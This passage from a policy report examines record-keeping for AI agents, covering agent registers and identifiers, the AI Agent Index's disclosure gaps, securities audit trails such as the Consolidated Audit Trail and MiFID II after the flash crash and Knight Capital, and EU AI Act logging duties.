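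The list of things to log also gives less detail on agents' definitions than on events. "Inputs" could include the agent's instructions, but the auditability principle does not explicitly mention the version in force, the owner or the approver. A separate principle on traceable identity covers part of this. Under it, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers, credentials with a limited scope and lifetime, and proof of who authorised them. Model developers should signal material changes to a model, and deployers should then renew the attestation behind the agent's credentials. For the refund agent, this would alert the shop to a model update that it had not requested and might not otherwise notice.

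The consensus report is not binding and describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one. The companion volume describes its findings as exploratory. It also relies heavily on what AI developers have published about their own practices, so it is better evidence of what developers recommend than of what they do.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, addresses organisations more directly in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026 and updated on 20 May. The framework states that "identity management has to be extended to agents", so that an organisation can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. This requires at least two items from the table above for every agent, an identifier and an owner. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit*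 (2026) reports that the May version drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on managing agent identities, controlling changes and monitoring agents that use outside tools. Change control is most relevant to the refund, because it produces evidence that someone approved version 4 and of when that version began.

The update also includes case studies on multi-agent systems and on agents bought from third parties, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it built them or not. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework therefore could not be enforced against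 a shop that kept no definitions, but the shop might struggle to defend itself if a customer sued over a refund.

### What developers publish: the AI Agent Index

Neither Singapore document shows how much companies write down. The nearest evidence is the AI Agent Index, a public database of what developers disclose about their products. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition and found that developers disclosed ample information about what agents could do but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer systems in greater depth and uses different criteria, so comparing counts between the editions would be misleading.

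Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each product had to be publicly available, general-purpose, usable without software engineering skills, and able to make at least three tool calls on its own and change things in its environment. It also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 include 12 chat applications (such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent), 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

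Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. Each person handled certain fields across all the products, which should make the entries more comparable, and at least one other annotator reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

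The AI Agent Index found no information for 227 of its 1,350 fields, or about 17%. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, eight for each product, 135 (56%) were empty. Business platforms were missing 66% of these, browser agents 60% and chat applications 44%. Twenty-five of the 30 products disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields.

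Ten products in the AI Agent Index give users detailed traces of an agent's actions, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A company choosing one of these platforms would have to ask the vendor about this before it could promise anyone an audit.

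The Index enters "None found" where the researchers found nothing public and "None" only where they confirmed an absence. A "None found" entry doesn't show that the developer has no internal record, since a developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. Even a full entry describes a product rather than a particular agent at work. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different providers, so the product's name doesn't identify the model. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms, selects the model automatically. Its customers configure the agents and set their permissions but cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every use.

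A recorded definition of a Breeze agent would therefore have to combine HubSpot's record of the model with the customer's record of purpose, owner, permissions and dates. Public documentation could supply only part of HubSpot's record. The Index also leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build only for internal use, so it can't show whether a bank keeps proper definitions of its own agents.

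### Identifiers and registers

A register is of limited use if people can't match the agents they encounter to its entries. Of the 30 products in the Index, seven publish stable names and network addresses that websites can use to recognise them. Six others present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. A site's operator can use the signature to see where a request came from, but would need further information to learn which user had asked for it.

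NIST is working on identifiers for agents inside organisations. Booth and colleagues ask what data an agent's identity needs, and propose linking agents to specific users and each logged action to the agent that took it. They want to build on existing standards such as the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which automates how organisations create, update and withdraw accounts across many systems. It could do the same for agents. If the shop retired its refund agent, one instruction could close the agent's accounts in both the order system and the payment system.

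Companies and industry groups appear to want something similar. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request about agent security. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others asked for agents to have unique, verifiable credentials that an organisation can revoke at machine speed, and GoDaddy proposed a naming service tied to internet domain names. Several of these companies sell identity or domain services, so they have a commercial interest in such proposals. The filings broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but don't fully cover agents. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports comments more closely related to auditing, in which two industry coalitions asked for records that distinguish what a person intended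 from what the agent did and keep the limits of the delegation open to review.

NIST has not yet turned this into guidance. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the US government's abbreviation for super intelligence), has a summary of the comments and lists a draft project description among the next steps.

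China is moving towards a central register. According to the Singapore consensus report, an implementation guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a platform where people can look up an agent's developer, deployment method, declared capabilities and compliance certification. A Chinese standards committee is also developing separate identifiers for an agent package and for each running instance. Under that scheme, the receipt checker's definition would have one identifier and each of its 300 helpers would have its own, so the register could stay small while the logs identified every copy.

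### Objections to registers

Maintaining definitions takes staff time, particularly in a company with hundreds of agents that change every week. In a post on weak identity practices, NIST acknowledges that a mature security framework takes time to build, but argues that falling back on outdated practices could destroy much of the value of agents. That argument is about security and includes no estimate of cost. A better answer may be that a program can copy the model, tools and permissions from the agent's settings. A person has to supply the purpose, rules and approval, but only when they change, whereas the log grows with every action.

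Registers also go out of date. The AI Agent Index website describes the latest edition as a snapshot of 31 December 2025 that may contain errors. That is adequate for research on transparency, but an auditor could not use it to establish what a product did on a given day in September 2026. A company can do better with its own register by issuing credentials that expire, and only to agents with a current entry. If nobody updates an agent's entry, its credentials lapse and it stops working, which somebody will notice. An entry can still be wrong while the credentials are valid, for instance if a tool changes without notice.

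Unregistered agents are a harder problem. An employee may connect a personal agent to the order system with her own password, and the log will show only the employee. The consensus report cites a proposal from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, that agents should never pose as the user and should prove who they are and on whose behalf they act. This helps when the order system requires that proof and no longer accepts the employee's password alone from an agent. On the open web, a site can recognise a signed agent, but a missing signature is little help in identifying the others, since people do not sign their requests either. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's initial scope, though they may take up public-facing agents later.

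Finally, companies write these records about themselves. Staufer and colleagues note that nine developers published results on what their agents can do, often without comparable information on safety. They conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Requirements would fill some of the empty fields, but companies might still write the records themselves, as providers do with the EU's technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Outside checks can help. An investigator can compare the definition with the agent's settings and log, and a shop that had deposited the fingerprint of version 4 with an outsider on 28 May could not later pass off a more lenient text as that version. But a purpose as vague as "assists customers" would pass both checks and rule out almost nothing the agent did.

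## Trading algorithms: an audit regime already in force

Securities markets have relied for decades on programs that trade without a person approving each step. One program may decide what to buy, while another splits the order into pieces and chooses an exchange for each. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and are much simpler than an agent built on a language model. But they are hard to investigate for the same reason as an agent network, because the evidence about one event is scattered across competing companies. Regulators in the United States and the EU have responded by dictating which records the companies keep. The US system also gathers those records in one place every trading day.

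### The flash crash and the missing records

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. The fall temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates the release of their preliminary findings to 18 May and of their final ones to 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

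The final report traced the start of the fall to a mutual fund company selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other firms' programs rapidly traded the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster. It seems to have followed its users' instructions, so an investigator looking only for a malfunction could have missed the cause.

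Regulators had no single record of how such programs interacted. They had to "cobble together disparate data" from systems that were incomplete, inaccurate, slow or hard to access, as the SEC wrote in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012). One of these systems, the electronic blue sheets, replaced paper questionnaires in the late 1980s. It covers only completed trades, as the SEC explains in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), and omits orders that were changed, cancelled or sent elsewhere. Regulators need those orders to detect spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead others without intending to complete them. Other audit trails did include orders, but each covered only part of the market, and their records often shared no field that investigators could use to join them reliably.

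The SEC proposed a single audit trail for the whole market on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The speed of the proposal suggests that some of the work had begun before the crash, though CNA presents the trail as a consequence of it. The proposal, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), also gave reasons beyond the crash, such as catching manipulators in time to freeze their profits. The SEC adopted the rule, known as Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system fully implemented on 15 July 2024.

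### Following one order

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is a central database of orders in US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when an order arises, moves to another firm, changes, trades or ends in cancellation. Suppose a client asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. In simplified form, and with invented identifiers, the trail would work like this:

1. Broker A records the order as A-17, with the time, the share, the size, the price and a code for the client.
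2. Broker A passes the order to broker B under the identifier R-4 and reports that it has done so. Broker B reports receiving R-4 and gives the order its own identifier, B-52.
3. Broker B splits the order, sending 600 shares' worth to exchange X as B-52-1 and 400 to exchange Y as B-52-2. It reports both.
4. Each exchange reports the identifier under which its piece arrived. X buys all 600 shares. Y buys 300, and broker B cancels the last 100.
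5. The database's operator follows the shared identifiers from A-17 through R-4 and B-52 to the two pieces, and assigns a single CAT-Order-ID to every event in the chain.

The exchanges call this a "daisy chain" in their plan. No company needs to see the whole chain. Exchange Y only has to report an identifier that broker B also reports, so it does not have to know that broker A exists.

When an order moves between firms, both the sender and the receiver report it. If broker A reports sending R-4 and nobody reports receiving it, the operator can see that something is missing. An auditor with a single log can't make this check. Some trading firms want the SEC to drop duplicate reports to save money, and in its concept release the SEC asked whether doing so would reduce accuracy.

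Regulators can also use the client's code to follow one client's trading through several brokers without seeing a name. Each broker converts the client's social security or tax number into a substitute value, and a separate, isolated system converts that value into the code. The method is weaker for foreign clients, who may give different identity documents to different brokers and so have several codes.

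Reports follow a fixed timetable, counted from the day of the trade:

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit their reports |
| Day 1, noon | The operator returns the errors it has found |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms resubmit corrected reports |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

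The trail also depends on clocks. Identifiers show that broker A sent an order before broker B received it, regardless of the time stamps. But accurate clocks are needed to tell whether broker A bought shares for itself just before or just after an unrelated client placed an order at broker C. Rule 6820 of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires brokers' clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of the atomic clock at NIST, or within one second if they are used only for manual orders. Two brokers' clocks could be wrong by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, so the sequence of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart may remain uncertain.

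The trail has gaps where information is never sent as an ordinary electronic message. Firms do not have to report certain spoken quotes and orders on exchange floors until 31 July 2030. Some instructions are settings on the connection between a broker and an exchange, so they apply to every order sent through it without appearing in the order itself. The rules generally require both the broker and the exchange to report these settings with each order, but since 2023 the SEC has let brokers omit six of them as long as the exchange reports them. The standing instructions and permissions given to AI agents are a close equivalent, since they affect every task but may not appear in any message.

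### Which algorithm made the decision?

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Under two of its technical standards, Delegated Regulations 2017/580 and 2017/590, the order record has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and another for the one responsible for execution. If a fund manager decides to buy and a program chooses the exchange and timing, the first field holds the manager's identifier and the second holds the program's.

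Each algorithm's identifier must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm may not reuse it for a different algorithm. This is stricter than recording a product name. The identifier still has limited value unless the firm can show what the code was on the day, so another standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires the firm to record every material change to its trading software. The record must state when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of. Much of this information also belongs in a recorded definition of an agent.

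The same regulation sets requirements for an algorithm before and after its release. A firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once in an emergency. Every year, it has to review its algorithms and controls, and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The risk management staff write a report on the review, the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, examine the report, and senior management approves it. A firm still mostly assesses itself, but a regulator can ask for the report and compare it with what the algorithms did.

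Delegated Regulation 2017/574, the clock standard that came with MiFID II, required high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, while the American rule allowed brokers 50 milliseconds. The limit was one millisecond for other automated trading and one second for trading by voice. Matching the accuracy to the speed of the activity seems sensible, since a microsecond clock would not improve the record of a telephone call.

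### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software update. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the causes in unusual detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The technical fault was in an order router, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges to fill them. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares bought and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

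In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the on/off setting that had activated it. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. The setting now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

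When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders it had already filled. Within about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

The missed server explains how the trades began, but the SEC's case was mostly about the firm's controls:

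- Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to do so.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either, so the person watching had to know it.
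- Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. That seems right for this incident, though a second technician can overlook a server too. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have helped against a wider range of faults. Knight had a similar warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

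Knight's paperwork was also faulty. US rules require a broker to keep a written description of its risk controls. Knight's description initially left out a trading group that produced a large share of its orders, and in periodic reviews staff had to spend considerable time correcting the document before they could assess any controls. Knight's initial assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Neither it nor the periodic reviews covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an honest mistake but still counted it as a violation.

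Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of the firm's loss. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls.

By coincidence, the rule creating the Consolidated Audit Trail appeared in the Federal Register on the day of Knight's losses. A working trail would have shown 212 customer orders turning into millions of smaller ones, but only after Knight had lost the money, because regulators see raw data two days later. It would not have recorded the missed server, the 97 emails or the certificate. To learn about those, the SEC needed Knight's internal records, and an investigator of an agent network would probably need equivalent records.

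### Cost, privacy and the fight over funding

The most common complaint about the audit trail is its cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. One reason is that the database received 154 trillion events in 2024, far more than the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year expected in the plan. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate. At the 2024 volume, that is roughly one dollar per million events, not counting what firms spend on preparing their reports.

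Some of the savings came from keeping less evidence or processing it more slowly. The operator may now delete all data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The flash crash investigation took almost five months, so a slightly slower inquiry into a similar event could lose those quotes unless somebody had saved a copy.

Critics also object to collecting so much sensitive information in one place. A thief could learn how firms trade, and conservative critics regard the database as government surveillance of investors. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme, called for abolishing it. In response, the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made the change permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete details they already held. Regulators can still follow a client by code, but they have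 to ask the broker for the name. This is slower, but the delay seems acceptable because an investigator usually needs names for only a small number of suspicious orders.

The exchanges paid the whole cost of the consolidated audit trail until the SEC approved a plan in 2023 to share it with brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a federal appeals court struck down the approval in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that splits the trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in court within days. A separate lawsuit challenges the SEC's authority to order the trail at all.

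On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. The proposed Rule 17a-26 would replace Rule 613. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the SEC considers the trail necessary but thinks that ownership by 29 exchanges and associations has made it hard to run. Brokers would report substantially the same information, and the clock rules would carry over. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The existing reporting duties continue until the SEC adopts a final rule.

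SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* supports the change. SIFMA represents brokers, who now share the trail's costs and would benefit if taxpayers took them over. But its argument about incentives has some merit, because the regulator that decides how much data to collect would also have to justify the expense to Congress. The main argument against abolishing the trail is that no other source contains orders from across the whole market. CNA reports that the SEC has used the trail's data to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme in which a trader profited from advance knowledge of others' orders. This one case shows that investigators use the data, but not that the trail's benefits exceed its cost.

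### What agent networks could borrow

The chain of identifiers would work for agents with little change. In the case of the disclosed email, the employee's request would receive an identifier, which the first agent would pass on with the task. The second agent would record the identifier and attach it to the call that sends the email. If either agent failed to log the handoff, an auditor could find the gap from the other's log. This check would fail if both agents used the same faulty logging software, which is more likely within one company than between two competing brokers.

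The EU's separate fields for decision and execution would also be useful in agent logs. If one agent plans a refund and a helper makes the payment, an investigator whose log lists only the program that called the payment tool would be led to the helper instead of the agent that planned the refund.

Synchronizing clocks should be easier for agents than for traders, because language models respond so slowly that the American tolerance of 50 milliseconds would probably be enough for most investigations. Companies would also have to agree on which moment to record, since an agent may request a payment several seconds before the payment service completes it.

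Message formats are a greater obstacle. A share order has a few fields with agreed meanings, such as the share, the price and the quantity, so a program can check whether a broker bought more than the client asked for. Agents, however, often delegate in ordinary language. An auditor can use identifiers to prove that one agent told another to "sort out this customer's account", but not to determine whether that included closing it. Markets have also struggled with free-form communication, as the exemption for spoken quotes shows.

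Markets also restrict who can connect. A program can reach a US exchange only through a registered broker, which is responsible for the orders it lets through. By contrast, anyone can start an agent and connect it to a website, often without registering it anywhere. If one company in a chain keeps no identifiers, auditors may be unable to link the records on either side of it.

The SEC has authority over every broker and exchange in the chain, and it still needed fourteen years to get the audit trail fully working. No regulator has similar authority over all the developers, businesses and tool providers whose agents might meet. Some engineers are therefore trying to link records without a central collector, and two draft internet standards take this approach. Banks, payment services and cloud providers could also take on part of the broker's role by refusing requests from agents without a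 valid identifier. But each would see only the actions that passed through its own service, and a strict provider might lose customers to a more lenient one.

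## The EU AI Act: record-keeping duties for high-risk systems

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as *high-risk*. They mostly set out what the logs should make possible and leave companies to decide what to record. Securities regulators could specify the fields of an order record because share orders are much alike, but the AI Act covers systems as varied as medical devices, exam marking and credit scoring. Companies do not have to follow the logging rules yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, moved the first deadline from August 2026 to December 2027.

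### When a network of agents is high-risk

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether an agent is high-risk depends on what people use it for rather than how it works. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The other high-risk systems are those intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

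Suppose a software vendor sells a recruitment product made of three agents, and a retailer uses it to hire shop staff. The first agent extracts qualifications from CVs, the second scores each applicant against the job description, and the third ranks the applicants and drafts rejections. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor is the *provider* because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The retailer is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. A vendor outside the EU has the same duties if the system's output is used in the EU.

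According to Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count components that combine to influence a high-risk decision, including linked agents, as one system. On this reading, the vendor could not treat the first agent as separate because it only summarises documents. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions, but never those that profile people. Scoring applicants on how well they would do a job is probably profiling.

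A system can also become high-risk after the sale. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. If the retailer did this, Article 25 would make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor would have to supply technical documentation and describe known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. If it had, the retailer could have a provider's duties without the records it needs to fulfil them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a vendor's own product can still be classified as high-risk when its terms of service exclude high-risk uses, if its other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

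The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the definition of an AI system may miss agents' autonomous actions. The definition includes decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments", which seems broad enough to cover an agent that sends a rejection, but the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. The Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to the Act in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this entry creates no logging duty.

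### What the vendor and the retailer must record

The Act spreads its record-keeping duties over several articles:

| Article | Duty | Who | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events | Provider | Technical |
| 13 | Explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Provider | Technical |
| 19, 26 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Provider, deployer | Technical |
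| 11, Annex IV | Write technical documentation and keep it current | Provider | Both |
| 18 | Keep the documentation for ten years | Provider | Administrative |
| 17 | Run a written quality management system | Provider | Administrative |
| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Provider | Both |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | Administrative |

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) pairs Article 12 with recital 71 in the Act's introduction. Under that recital, traceability requires both information on how a system was developed and automatic records of events throughout its lifetime.

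According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. For the recruitment product, an entry showing that the scoring agent had switched to a new model would serve the first purpose. A year of scores might reveal that applicants with foreign degrees were doing steadily worse, which would serve the second. Entries showing how often recruiters overrode the ranking would serve the third. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests that logging each model output and its circumstances can contribute to all three.

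Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention tool calls, delegation or approvals for recruitment systems. It also requires only that these systems be able to log, so a retailer that switched logging off would have no logs to keep, though it would probably breach its duty to monitor the system.

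Article 13 matters because a complete log can still be unreadable. The retailer can do little with the entry "score 41, rule 7" unless the vendor's instructions explain rule 7.

The technical documentation contains much of what belongs in a recorded definition. Annex IV requires the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, the other AI systems it interacts with, its test results and the changes made during its lifetime. Test reports must be dated and signed by whoever is responsible. But this documentation describes the vendor's product, not the retailer's settings. If the retailer tells the scoring agent to reject anyone with less than five years' experience, the Act does not require the retailer to keep a dated history of that setting.

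The vendor's quality management system must include written procedures for modifying the product, keeping records and reporting incidents, and must set out who is responsible for what. A review under Article 17 should expose gaps like the one at Knight Capital, which had no written procedure for a second person to check a software installation. Small and medium-sized companies may meet some of these requirements in a simplified way.

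After the sale, the vendor must collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as it is in use, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. The vendor works from a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

A serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination against applicants could qualify even if nobody was injured. The vendor generally has 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the national authority. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The vendor must also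 investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authority. This could rule out rewriting the scoring agent's instructions right after a complaint.

Authorities can demand the logs if they give reasons. A rejected applicant can ask the retailer to explain the system's role in the decision, but the Act does not give applicants a right to see the logs.

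### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules on high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the new dates beside the article's unchanged wording, and *Agentic process evidence* (October 2026) gives the same dates.

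The Omnibus postponed only part of one chapter. The articles on monitoring after sale and incident reporting are in another chapter and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the article defining such systems does not apply yet, so the vendor probably has nothing to report under them before December 2027.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect may stay exempt for much longer. If the vendor puts its product on the market in November 2027, the rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling copies of the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the language model behind an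 agent is a significant change of design. An auditor would want to treat it as one, since a new model can change every score even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into specifications that engineers can implement. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to show in some other way that its logs meet the Act's requirements.

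Two standards on logging are in preparation. prEN 18229-1, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft European standard that went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, is further along. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version. If that date holds, the vendor will have less than six months to adapt its product before the first deadline.

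ISO/IEC 24970 covers common logging capabilities and an *information model*, an agreed structure for the records. It is meant for use with a company's risk management system, which suggests that two vendors with different views of their risks could both follow the standard and log different events. The Commission also has to write guidelines on Article 12 and on the duties of deployers, which could fill some of the gap if the standards arrive late.

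### When one company's agent calls another's

Suppose the scoring agent sends each diploma to a verification agent run by a third company, and the verification agent replies that a genuine degree does not exist. The vendor's log should contain the call and the reply, but an auditor needs the third company's records to find out why the reply was wrong.

Whether those records exist depends partly on a contract. Article 25(4) requires the vendor of a high-risk product and the supplier of any AI system, model, tool or service used in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus added models to this list and made breaches punishable by fines. The vendor could use the agreement to demand logs and a shared identifier for each request, but the article mentions neither, and it exempts most free and open-source tools. If the verification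 agent is also a high-risk product, its provider must build logging into it. But if the scoring agent finds a verification service on the open web during a task, there may be no agreement, and the Act has no general logging duty for systems that are not high-risk.

Even when both companies keep logs, nothing in Article 12 ensures that the logs match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that in agent systems no single log captures the whole decision. The AI Act has no equivalent of the shared identifiers in the US audit trail for stock trading.

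Incident reports have the same weakness. Nugteren, a policy fellow at the research institute Mila who also works for Microsoft, notes that each provider reports only what it can see in its own logs. The developer of an underlying model may also report to the EU's AI Office while the vendor reports to a national authority. The Omnibus reduces this split where one company or group develops both the model and the system, since the AI Office now supervises most such systems and receives their incident reports. The change does not help when a recruitment vendor builds on somebody else's model.

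Nugteren proposes verifiable identifiers for agents, structured logs of their interactions and joint investigations by the companies involved. She also wants a way for outsiders to report suspected failures, because users and researchers may notice a pattern that no provider can see. The Act already provides part of this by letting anyone complain to an authority about an infringement, but a person who sees two agents produce a strange result may not know which company has broken which rule. Her other proposals seem well aimed at the gap, but the identifiers would need to extend beyond high-risk systems, or the record would still omit the verification service on the open web.

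### Is six months long enough?

Some errors are too rare to notice quickly. Suppose the verification agent wrongly rejects one diploma in 200, and the retailer receives 100 applications a month. That is one error every two months on average. If somebody spots the pattern after 18 months, about nine applicants have been affected, but if the retailer deletes its logs after six months, it can examine only about three of those cases.

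The Act requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A vendor that knows its system's errors emerge slowly should keep its logs for longer. But the vendor first decides what is appropriate, and the logs may be gone by the time an authority disagrees. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data, but only data the company has not already deleted. It can also impose penalties for up to five years after an infringement, ten times the minimum period for logs.

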